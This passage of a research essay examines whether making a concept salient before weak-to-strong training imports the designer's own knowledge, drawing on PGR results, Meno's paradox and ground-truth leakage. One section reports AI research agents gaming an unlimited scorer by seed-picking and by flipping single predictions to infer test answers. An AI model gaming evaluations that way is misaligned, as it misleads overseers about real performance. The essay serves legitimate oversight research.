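# Does making a concept salient before weak supervision smuggle in the supervisor's own knowledge?

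## How a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and what salience means

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained only on a less capable model's answers becomes more accurate than the model that gave them. Researchers study this as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face with future AI systems. Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely by having people rate a model's outputs, then reinforcing the ones rated highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. When a system writes a million lines of intricate code, its raters will make mistakes, and it then matters whether the system learns what they meant to reward or what they rewarded by accident.

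Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI opened this line of research with an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They used a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the system being trained.

### The experiment

Both models are already pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, but they have not been trained on the task. The experiment then has four steps.

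1. The experimenters finetune the small model, which means that they train it further on one task, using ground-truth labels (correct answers). This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor answers a fresh set of questions. Its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
3. The experimenters finetune the large model on the weak labels alone. This model is the strong student.
4. They finetune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

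All three models then take the same test. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. In an image recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a student built on a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42.

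On 22 language tasks, converted into yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, with a PGR of roughly 0.1. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source research group, replicated the basic effect with openly available models, finding a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

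In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. On a chat-preference task, methods devised by a team of AI agents reached 0.97, while established methods tuned by hand for a week reached 0.23 at best. One of the agents' better methods gave no clear gain on a production-scale model. The agents could also send predictions to a scorer as often as they liked, so ground-truth labels guided the choice of method even though no student trained on them.

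An intervention may improve the large model under any supervision, which also raises the ceiling used to calculate PGR. If some extra step lifts the student in the example from 75% to 81% and the ceiling from 90% to 95%, the PGR is 0.6 against the new ceiling and 0.7 against the old one. In such cases, Burns and colleagues used the new ceiling, which is the stricter comparison. PGR also doesn't account for how well the large model performs without finetuning. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors scored below the same model without finetuning, so a positive PGR there would not have shown that the weak labels helped.

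### Why any gain is surprising

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor. A student that matched perfectly would copy the supervisor's errors as well as its correct answers, so it would get the same score and have a PGR of 0. In the worked case, to get 75 answers right out of 100 instead of 60, the student must disagree with the supervisor on at least 15 questions, and training on weak labels penalizes each disagreement. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation. They saw early signs of this when the gap between the models was large, as the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

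They also tested what happens when imitation is easy. They added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student could match the weak labels by copying. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Another test compared two kinds of supervisor error at the same overall accuracy. The student barely improved on the supervisor when the errors came from a simpler classifier that it could reproduce exactly, but it became far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random flips with no pattern to learn.

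So the gain depends on which errors the student can pick up, and theoretical work supports this. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes the student as inheriting the errors it can represent and says it may filter out the rest. In its two-dimensional example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 if their largest error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if it lies inside. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that, in a simple regression model, the amount filtered out depends on the number of weakly labelled examples or the size of the student, whichever is more limited. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for an idealised model that a gain is possible when pretraining starts the student close enough to the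 right answer, and that the supervisor's bias eventually stops the improvement.

EleutherAI makes the same point in terms of prior belief. The weak labels fit the hypothesis "answer as the supervisor would" better than "answer correctly", because only the first accounts for the errors. A student that still moves towards correct answers must have started with a strong prior in favour of them. Burns and colleagues are referring to this prior when they call a concept salient to a model.

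### What salience means and how to measure it

Salience is how readily a pretrained model picks up a concept from little or ambiguous evidence. A student can always learn at least two concepts from weak labels, the intended one and the supervisor's habits, and its behaviour depends on their relative salience. Earlier research on "shortcuts", where a classifier relies on an incidental cue such as the background of a photograph, used a similar concept. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls it availability, and finds that a model can rely on a highly available feature over one that predicts the answer better.

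Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions, but their paper contains three ways to approach the concept.

The most direct measure of salience is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads an input. If such a simple classifier can find the right answers, the concept is easy to read from the activations. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on ground-truth labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for finetuning the whole model on those labels. When Burns and colleagues first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on ground truth, accuracy rose to 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the true concept easier to read. But a probe's score is only a rough measure. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description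 Length*, point out that probes can score about as well on arbitrary synthetic labels as on real linguistic properties, and propose taking into account the effort a probe needs to reach its score.

A researcher can also prompt the model with a one-sentence description of the task, perhaps with a handful of solved examples. If that is enough to get good answers, the concept is easy to elicit. Such prompts did badly with most of the model sizes that Burns and colleagues tried, but with the largest models, five correctly solved examples worked about as well as finetuning on many tasks.

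The remaining measure is how little the model has to change. Burns and colleagues suggest that a natural concept should require only a small change, and they hope researchers could check this without the ground-truth labels needed to score the probe and the prompt. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, in models with billions, closed up to half of the gap between the model before training and the fully finetuned model.

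These measures can give different results. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new name, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained each model on some of the places (Paris goes with crab) without explaining the rule, then tested it on others, such as Munich. Across eleven models and 70 relations, the score of a linear probe before training predicted success on new examples very well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. How well the model could recall the original fact when prompted was less predictive, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation came from its overlap with the probe score. A model can apparently state a fact on request and still generalize poorly from training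 that relies on it. The study is correlational, and its training labels contained no errors, so it does not establish which measure matters for weak supervision. But since the measures can differ, a claim to have made a concept "more salient" should specify the measure used. That measure should also be independent of the gain it is meant to explain, because salience can't explain why a student generalizes well if good generalization is the only evidence of salience.

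### Ways to raise salience

A salience intervention makes the intended concept more salient to the student before or during training on weak labels. The four main kinds require different things from the person who designs the training.

For the chatbot preference task, Burns and colleagues increased salience through further language-model training on relevant text. The student learned to predict both good and bad replies, with the human preferences removed. The designer has to know which text bears on the task, but not which replies are better. A more recent method also requires somebody who can state the desired principles, because developers now train models on documents describing them before the main alignment training, as *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) recounts. Descriptions may not be enough, though. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*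 (2026), the benefit for principles left out of the later training shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of them with descriptions. Providing demonstrations requires a designer who can recognise the right behaviour in a particular case.

A prompt or task description names the concept. For one set of science questions, Burns and colleagues told the model that it would see a question and an answer, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct. The designer needs a word for the concept, here "correct", and some confidence that the model understands that word as intended. The prompt does not specify which answers are correct.

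A first round of training on weak labels seems to require nothing from the designer beyond the labels already in hand. Burns and colleagues propose such a round as preparation for a simpler method, such as a linear probe, because it raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78%. But those probes were trained on ground truth, so the result shows that the concept had become easier to find, but not whether weak labels alone would find it. One of the methods in Wen and colleagues uses only weak labels. It trains the student first on the half of the examples about which the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Here the designer adds the assumption that the supervisor is more often right when it is confident.

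Choosing internal features means searching the student's activations for a direction that corresponds to the concept and building the training around it. Another method in Wen and colleagues looks for a direction that gives consistent answers, so that if reply A is rated better than reply B, B is rated worse than A when the order is reversed. The search needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The designer must know which consistency rule the concept obeys and have grounds for thinking that the direction found is the intended concept rather than another that obeys the same rule. The full method, which has several further stages, reached 0.93.

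### Eliciting and teaching

All of these interventions depend on the student already having the concept. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it has, and teaching means giving it knowledge it lacked. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can produce in practice with a limited budget of attempts and training. Making behaviour within that range more frequent is elicitation, and extending the range is what they call creation. We cannot tell from a better score which has happened, since the model may now usually give an answer it used to give once in a hundred attempts.

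The amount of information needed is a better guide. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits of usable information a model absorbs from its training labels, and explain why a few examples can have a large effect. If a model already has 1,024 candidate rules and a single example fits only one of them, that example picks out the rule rather than teaching it. This removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, although a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

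Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can pick out a feature in this way. Pretraining gives their student, a small neural network, a low-dimensional space that contains the feature, but not the feature's exact direction. Training on the weak model's outputs finds the direction, and the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of that space, not that of the whole input. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to the supervisor's level, so it explains elicitation better than it explains how a student could overtake its supervisor.

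If weak supervision works by elicitation, the student had its advantage over its supervisor before it saw any weak labels, and a salience intervention helps bring that advantage out. But whoever chose the text, wrote the prompt or decided which internal direction to trust already had some idea of the concept. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the student and how much from what the designer already knew.

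## The objection that the designer supplies what the model seems to learn

According to the circularity objection, a salience intervention works because a designer who already understands the concept points the student towards it, so the improvement reflects the designer's knowledge. The objection applies only to the extra gain from the intervention. GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks from plain training on weak labels, without anyone making the concepts more salient, so the objection does not apply to that result. If a salience intervention then raises a student from 75% to 81%, the objection applies only to the six-point gain.

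Nobody seems to have published the whole objection. Parts of it appear in a position paper on computer vision, in the limitations researchers acknowledge in a related training method, and in readers' comments on the OpenAI experiment.

### The argument

Put together in their strongest form, the pieces give an argument with five premises.

1. Weak labels fit more than one concept, so a salience intervention helps only if it favours the intended concept over the others.
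2. To favour the intended concept, the designer must pick it out.
3. To pick out a concept, the designer must already have it.
4. The extra gain depends on this choice, and would disappear if the designer picked out the wrong concept.
5. When people supervise a system more capable than themselves, the designer knows no more than the supervisor does.

Conclusion: the extra gain measures knowledge that the supervisor's side already had, so it is not learning beyond the supervisor.

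The argument includes Premise 5 because the experiments differ from the situation they are meant to represent. In the OpenAI experiment, the supervisor was a small language model, and the designers were researchers who understood the tasks far better than it did. A prompt from them could give the student information the supervisor lacked, in which case the student would outperform its supervisor partly because of the researchers' help. People overseeing a system more capable than themselves have no better-informed outsider to write the prompt.

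There is good evidence that the aim of an intervention matters. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a language model without labels for the task itself. On a collection of political claims, most of the methods picked up the claims' political leaning, even though the researchers had prompted the model for their truth. The study did not cover training on weak labels, but EleutherAI expects something similar there. A student that repeatedly relabelled its own training data might learn whatever function was most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

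Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples of bad behaviour while a prompt asks for that behaviour, which makes the model less likely to misbehave once the prompt is gone. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) lists as a limitation that the designer must know the unwanted behaviour before training in order to write the prompt. The procedure for choosing a good prompt also requires a way to measure the behaviour. In one experiment in a second 2025 paper with the same main title, prompts worked better the more accurately they described the trait.

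The closest thing to a general statement of the objection comes from computer vision, where *Position* (Lao, 2026) argues that training without labels still involves human supervision, which has moved into the choice of data and training objective. For example, a photographer who centres an object has already decided what the picture is of, and a researcher who trains a model to treat mirror images as equivalent has decided that left and right do not matter. That decision is reasonable for most objects but harmful for road signs.

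This objection applies to one of the cleaner results in Burns and colleagues. The student in their image recognition experiment used DINO, a vision model pretrained on images without class labels, and they present the experiment as free of the worry that the student had seen human answers in pretraining. But Lao shows that DINO models do better on ImageNet, the benchmark used in that experiment, when researchers add more pictures centred on a single object to the training data, and worse when the added pictures are more generic. Human choices about pictures had therefore helped make the categories easy to find.

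Lao mainly wants researchers to disclose the assumptions they relied on, and does not conclude that such gains are illegitimate. Learning without any assumptions is impossible, and some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than human judgement. In the DINO case, photographers and dataset builders made the relevant choices, so the human knowledge that reached the student came from them, not from whoever later designed the training on weak labels.

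Premises 2 and 3 also create a dilemma: designers who have the concept get back something they already knew, while those who lack it cannot aim the intervention at it and may strengthen the wrong concept.

The argument is weakest at its last step. The premises show that the gain depends on the designer's choice, but the conclusion is that the gain measures the designer's knowledge. For example, a reader who asks a librarian for a book on beekeeping gets the right book only because of the request, but the request contains almost none of the book's content. Premise 3 has a related problem, because people can have a concept to different degrees. Someone may use the word "valid" competently and still misjudge half the arguments they read. The premise is plausible if having a concept means being able to refer to it, but the conclusion requires something closer to being able to apply it correctly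 in each case.

### What "beyond the supervisor" could mean

How much damage the objection does depends on what people mean when they say that a student has gone beyond its supervisor. They could mean any of these:

- The student is more accurate than the labels it trained on.
- The student is more accurate than the supervisor could be with any amount of effort.
- The student uses concepts that the supervisor lacks.

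PGR measures the student's accuracy relative to the weak supervisor's, so a positive PGR stays positive even if the objection is right. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 81%, the student is more accurate, whoever designed the training. The objection can only change what explains the gain, and the designer's understanding of the concept is not enough to explain it. For a set of ethical scenarios, Burns and colleagues told the model to respond with 1 if an excuse was valid. Whoever wrote that instruction had not labeled any of the excuses, so the instruction alone cannot explain the student's answer on any particular one.

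It is harder to assess whether a student can be more accurate than its supervisor could be with any amount of effort. Weak labels may be quick judgements, and a supervisor with more time, better tools and expert advice might get every case right. In that case, a salience intervention saves work but doesn't tell supervisors anything they couldn't have found out themselves. For some concepts, though, no realistic effort would let a supervisor judge every case. A child can learn what a prime number is in a few minutes, but nobody could work out by hand whether a 300-digit number with no small factors is prime. So having a concept doesn't limit how far a student could outdo the person who has it. The objection doesn't rule this out, but the experiments can't confirm it for human supervisors, because researchers can only score a student on questions whose answers they already have.

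The objection is most damaging for concepts the supervisor lacks. A designer who has no word for a concept and no other way to indicate it cannot write a prompt for it, choose text about it or recognise the corresponding direction inside the model. A student might still come to use such a concept, but not because anyone had aimed at it. Burns and colleagues used prompts about whether answers are correct, excuses are valid and statements are just. These are all familiar ideas, so their experiments give no evidence about concepts the designer lacks.

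The objection may matter less for AI safety than it first appears. Burns and colleagues would most like to elicit a highly capable model's ability to tell whether its behaviour is safe, whether a statement is true, whether it has followed an instruction faithfully and whether code has security holes. People already have these concepts but would be unable to apply them to a million lines of code. The researchers therefore mostly need accuracy that no human effort could match, and the objection does not rule that out. But they also assume that the model will extend these concepts to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. A designer cannot check that assumption just by having the ordinary concepts.

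### Meno's paradox

The dilemma closely resembles a much older one in Plato's *Meno*, though nobody writing about weak supervision seems to have made the comparison. Meno asks, "how will you enquire, Socrates, into that which you do not know?" He adds that even if Socrates found the right answer, he would have no way of knowing it was the one he was looking for.

Meno's challenge has two parts, and both apply to salience interventions. The first is knowing what to look for. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) cites a reading by Terence Irwin on which the difficulty is being unable to distinguish the object of inquiry from other things. A designer who has to favour one concept over others that fit the same labels faces this difficulty. The second is recognising the object once it is found, and a designer also needs some way to tell that the student has learned the intended concept.

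The usual reply is that knowledge comes in degrees. *Meno's Paradox*, an introductory page at Fordham University, explains that we seldom know a thing's nature completely but are seldom wholly ignorant of it, and that inquiry can make implicit knowledge explicit. Socrates illustrates this by asking an uneducated slave how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The slave first suggests doubling the side, which quadruples the area, and after more questions he arrives at the square built on the diagonal. Socrates takes this as a sign that the slave is recollecting something he already knew.

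A sceptic will point out that Socrates, in Plato's *Meno*, knows the answer and asks the slave leading questions. The facts are then consistent both with the questions drawing out knowledge the slave already had and with Socrates supplying it. In weak-to-strong experiments, the designer is in Socrates' position and the student model is in the slave's.

Plato's example also shares a limitation with the experiments. The paradox comes up in a discussion of virtue, and Socrates says at the start that he does not know at all what virtue is. For his demonstration he switches to geometry, where he knows the answer. Researchers likewise test their methods on questions whose answers they can check, hoping to use them on questions whose answers they can't.

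EleutherAI reaches a similar conclusion about recognition. Even if a model generalizes in the desired way, someone has to verify that it did, which takes a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such a signal, people might not notice that a method is inadequate until it fails badly.

### How ground truth guided the choice of methods

The most concrete support for the objection is that experimenters do have such a signal, because they hold the ground-truth labels. Even when no student trains on those labels, they can influence the result if the designer uses them to decide which method to keep, how to set it up and when to stop training.

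Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against ground truth many times while developing them. As precautions, they tuned the settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, and they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. Methods that worked only because the researchers had fitted them to particular answers should have done badly on the held-out tasks. But the researchers may still have learned more generally which methods suit questions of this type, because all of these tasks were yes-or-no questions from popular benchmarks.

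Burns and colleagues' experiments with early stopping show how much a little of this information can raise the score. A student's true accuracy often peaks partway through training, so the score depends on when training stops. Compared with training to the end, choosing the stopping point by ground-truth test accuracy raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chat-preference task and about 15 points on the language tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was also 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point by agreement with weak labels.

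These comparisons used ground-truth labels only to select one version of the student from a single training run, and no student trained on them. Burns and colleagues call this selection cheating and say that it is not a valid method, and their main language results use weak labels to decide when to stop training. The 15 points therefore measure what hidden help could contribute and are not a correction to the headline results. One figure for a salience intervention does include this help. Extra language-model training on the replies, combined with ground-truth early stopping, brought PGR on the chat-preference task to between 0.3 and 0.4.

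The most successful method in the paper drew on a different piece of background knowledge, the proportion of "yes" answers in the data. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method converts the student's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions using a threshold set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". The designers knew that half was about right because they had balanced the datasets themselves. Setting the threshold this way made little difference in most cases but brought a significant improvement in a few. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions, which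 would remove the dependence on ground truth but introduce the supervisor's errors.

This problem has come up before in machine learning. For years, researchers trained ordinary classifiers on noisy labels and reported that elaborate methods could overcome the noise. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that many of these methods relied on a substantial set of correctly labelled examples for decisions such as when to stop training. Training directly on those examples beat all of the elaborate methods in almost every case. A later benchmark, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), includes this comparison as a baseline. Similarly, a salience intervention's score overstates its usefulness if choosing the intervention requires correct labels that people won't have when they need to use it.

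The automated study by Wen and colleagues, which allowed unlimited scoring, is a more extreme case. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

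This does not explain the whole result, though. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the agents' best method for chat preferences also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice that of methods tuned by hand. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The researchers adjusted some settings for the new tasks but did not change the methods. Scores on chat questions cannot have revealed the answers to mathematics questions, so the best method must have captured something more general.

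### If prompting works, was the knowledge already there?

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven language tasks. Prompting with five correctly solved examples rivalled finetuning on many of the tasks, but only for the largest models. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor instead, accuracy was lower, but the largest students still roughly matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the added confidence term generally did better still.

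One reader on the forum LessWrong took this as a reason to doubt how much training achieved. The reader argued that if five examples in a prompt can produce much of the improvement, the strong model may not need finetuning on the task at all, and the weak supervisor is only eliciting knowledge the model already had. The inference is reasonable for the largest models on these tasks, but not for the smaller students, which did poorly with prompts and better with training. Burns and colleagues also suspect that their setup overstates how well prompting works, because pretraining may have included many of these tasks in some form.

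The prompting result is often a better argument against calling the gain new learning than for crediting the designer. The objection is that the relevant knowledge comes from the designer, but according to the LessWrong comment the student already has it. If the student already knew the answers to thousands of science questions, the person who wrote "respond with 1 if the answer is correct" supplied only the choice of which knowledge to use and, where the prompt included them, the five correct labels.

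The student may not have had all the relevant knowledge before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) distinguishes elicitation from improvement that comes from the weak supervisor knowing things the strong model does not. The researchers sorted questions by whether the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on ground-truth labels each answered them correctly. After the student was trained on weak labels, its answers were more like those of the model trained on ground truth than those of the supervisor, but it also showed signs of having picked up some of the supervisor's own knowledge. That part of the gain came through the weak labels, and the designer did not need to have the knowledge behind it.

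## The reply that salience can be raised without naming the concept

One reply to the circularity objection is that a designer can favour the intended concept without identifying it, which the objection assumes is impossible. A model may come to represent a concept more clearly by training on more text, or on the weak labels it was going to get anyway, without anyone telling it what the concept is.

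Ordinary pretraining is the best example. The people who assemble a general pretraining corpus aren't aiming at "harmless" or "helpful", yet models get better at learning these concepts from weak labels as pretraining goes on. Yao and colleagues showed this with copies of two models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on a much smaller model's judgements about which replies were more harmless or more helpful. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the smaller model. Later copies beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off.

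Yao and colleagues also found that the student's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of a linear probe on the same saved copy. In one setting, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's. This fits the idea that the gain depends on salience, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each student's frozen internal activations. The student was therefore itself a kind of linear probe, trained on weak labels, so we would expect the two scores to rise together.

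Pretraining is also over before anyone designs the training on weak labels. The reply therefore answers the objection only if a designer can still raise salience at that point, and Burns and colleagues tried two ways of doing so.

### Training on unlabelled replies

The first was for the chat-preference task, where plain training on weak labels did worst. Developers usually prepare a model for this task by training it on demonstrations of good behaviour. Burns and colleagues instead trained the base models to predict the text of every reply in OpenAI's comparison data, with the human judgements removed, before giving the student the weak labels. On its own, this step, which they call generative finetuning, raised PGR from about 10% by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same step.

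Even with the adjusted ceiling, this comparison can mislead, because the student and the ceiling model had the extra step and the supervisor did not. Suppose that the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.10. If the step adds three points to any large model's score, the student scores 65% and the ceiling model 83%, and the PGR rises to 0.22 although the student has become no better at learning from weak labels. Burns and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the supervisors also received generative finetuning, and PGR still improved. If the step had only added the same number of points to all three models, PGR would not have changed.

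The precedent they cite is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a model to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the model's 4,096 internal units turned out to track whether the text was positive or negative. A cut-off on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

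The training text had no sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the concept emerged so cleanly, but suggest that knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps a model predict what the reviewer will write next. They did need labels to find the unit, which they identified by training classifiers on labelled examples and checking which units contributed most. Their model also started from scratch, so it learned the concept from the reviews, which also made the concept prominent. The students in the OpenAI experiment had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so generative finetuning could build on concepts they had.

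### What came in with the text

Removing the labels does not remove every trace of what people know. Somebody chose the text, and somebody wrote it.

Radford and colleagues say they chose reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and that it would be unrealistic to expect one from a corpus of novels. Their model set new records on sentences from film and product reviews, but it had no noticeable advantage at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and it did poorly at judging how close two image captions were in meaning. The choice of text largely determined which concepts would be easy to read from the model.

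In the chat experiment, who wrote the text is a bigger worry. Burns and colleagues point out that some of the replies may have come from humans or stronger models, which could leak information about quality. A model trained to predict replies learns what a typical reply looks like. If capable writers produced many of them, a typical reply is fairly good, and the student can learn a standard of quality without seeing any preferences. The weak labels then only have to connect "better" with "more like these replies". Burns and colleagues compare this to a general problem with pretraining. Their models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas future models may have abilities that no text in their training data demonstrates.

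They also suggest collecting the replies only from weaker models, which could settle the matter, but they leave this for future work. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment since. If the gain survived, expert writing could not explain it. A smaller gain would be harder to interpret, because replies from weak models may also be duller and less varied, and so teach the student less about the task in general.

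The nearest published experiment is probably *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), where the strong model first trains on replies written by weak models and then learns preferences between them. To get better replies, the method generates them by contrasting a weak model after alignment training with the same model before it. The selection therefore brings in information about what people prefer, even though no strong writer contributes.

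*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of choosing the text from the effect of having any extra text. The researchers trained models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. In the first stage, a model learned to write both replies to a prompt without being told which was better. In the second, it trained on human preference labels. To test how much the subject of the first-stage text matters, the researchers varied it but kept the same target task, judging summaries. The second stage used 5,000 labelled examples of that task.

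| Unlabelled text in the first stage | Accuracy on judging summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General replies, with summaries filtered out | 67.4% |
| General replies, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

The best choice of text added 18.2 points, and 10.9 of those came from text unrelated to summaries. So most of the benefit did not require the designer to know the target task, although the remaining 7.3 points did. Even the off-topic text was a deliberate choice, because it consisted of pairs of replies to the same prompt, the form the later task would take.

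This is good evidence that unlabelled replies help a model learn preferences, but it isn't evidence about weak supervision, because the labels in the second stage were real human preferences. It also doesn't rule out leakage, because Wang and colleagues took the reply pairs from existing preference datasets, ignoring the labels, and started from Llama chat models that had already been trained with human feedback.

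### Finetuning on the weak labels themselves

The other intervention in Burns and colleagues, a round of finetuning on the weak labels, seems to avoid these problems because it adds no text and uses only labels the student would train on anyway. It raised the accuracy of linear probes from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to finetuning the whole model on ground truth. Burns and colleagues relate this to earlier work on misleading cues in training data, where models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still had a surprisingly clear internal representation of the right concept.

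However, those probes were trained on correct answers, which a weak supervisor would not have. The experiment gives some indication of what weak labels can do alone, because the finetuned student's last layer is also a linear classifier on the model's final activations, and it was trained on weak labels. The student's own answers are therefore a fair guide to how much weak labels can extract from the improved representation. They were noticeably less accurate than the probe's, so the student's activations contained information about the correct answers that its own answers did not reflect, and extracting that information took correct labels.

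A very small number of correct labels might be enough if the concept is clear enough, though someone would still have to produce them. On one benchmark, Radford and colleagues' model needed only about a dozen labelled sentences to match earlier systems trained on the full dataset.

Finetuning on weak labels may also make the wrong concept easier to read. Burns and colleagues tested their probes on questions from the same datasets as the training questions, so a probe could score well by reading "correct by the standards of this dataset". In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in preference data. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained students on weak labels from one dataset, and tested them on the other two in the same group.

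Gains on the training dataset often failed to carry over to other datasets. The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged the student's activations from moving far from those of the pretrained model. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained without the penalty on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 1.5 points on a helpfulness dataset from Anthropic. With the penalty, it beat its supervisor by 3.6 and 8.2 points. The penalty didn't always help. A Qwen student trained on the same data with the penalty still did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on the Anthropic dataset.

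One explanation is that the pretrained model had a fairly general notion of a helpful reply, and training on weak labels shifted that notion towards one dataset's version. Le and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause. The datasets also differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotation rules, and much of the shortfall on new datasets remained even when students trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues had tried other ways to restrain finetuning, such as penalising large weights and limiting the updates to a few dimensions, and saw no improvement. But they tested on the datasets they had trained on, so a loss of generality would not have shown up.

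So finetuning on weak labels may make a concept easier to read in one setting while narrowing the student's version of it. A probe score from a single dataset can't show whether that narrowing has occurred.

### Attempts to use what the student already finds natural

Methods that rely more on the student's existing knowledge do not always help, though they might be expected to if salience can be raised without naming the concept. EleutherAI tried several such methods in its replication, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor. Most of them did no better than plain training on weak labels.

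EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. The second and third students were not consistently better than the first. EleutherAI also tried three changes to the training objective, and only the confidence term from the OpenAI paper looked promising. It beat the standard objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant on either of two tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079).

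The probe experiments had worse results. EleutherAI used weak labels to fit simple classifiers, called probes, to the pretrained student's activations, hoping they would pick up whatever was most salient in them. It then used the probes' predictions in place of the student's, as new training labels, or to find and discard the 10% of examples where probe and supervisor disagreed most. All three methods did poorly compared with plain training, although the probes occasionally beat it on a particular dataset.

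EleutherAI's explanation is that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for any intervention to add. EleutherAI also warns that larger models may behave differently. In the OpenAI experiments, the confidence term helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

These results give reason to doubt that salience is easy to raise by generic means, but they do not contradict either of Burns and colleagues' experiments. EleutherAI did not try generative finetuning, and it probed the base model before any training on weak labels, whereas the rise from 72% to 78% came from probing after that training. It also did not test the combination that would matter most to a real supervisor, which is finetuning on weak labels and then using a method that finds the concept without correct answers.

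### How much a choice of text specifies

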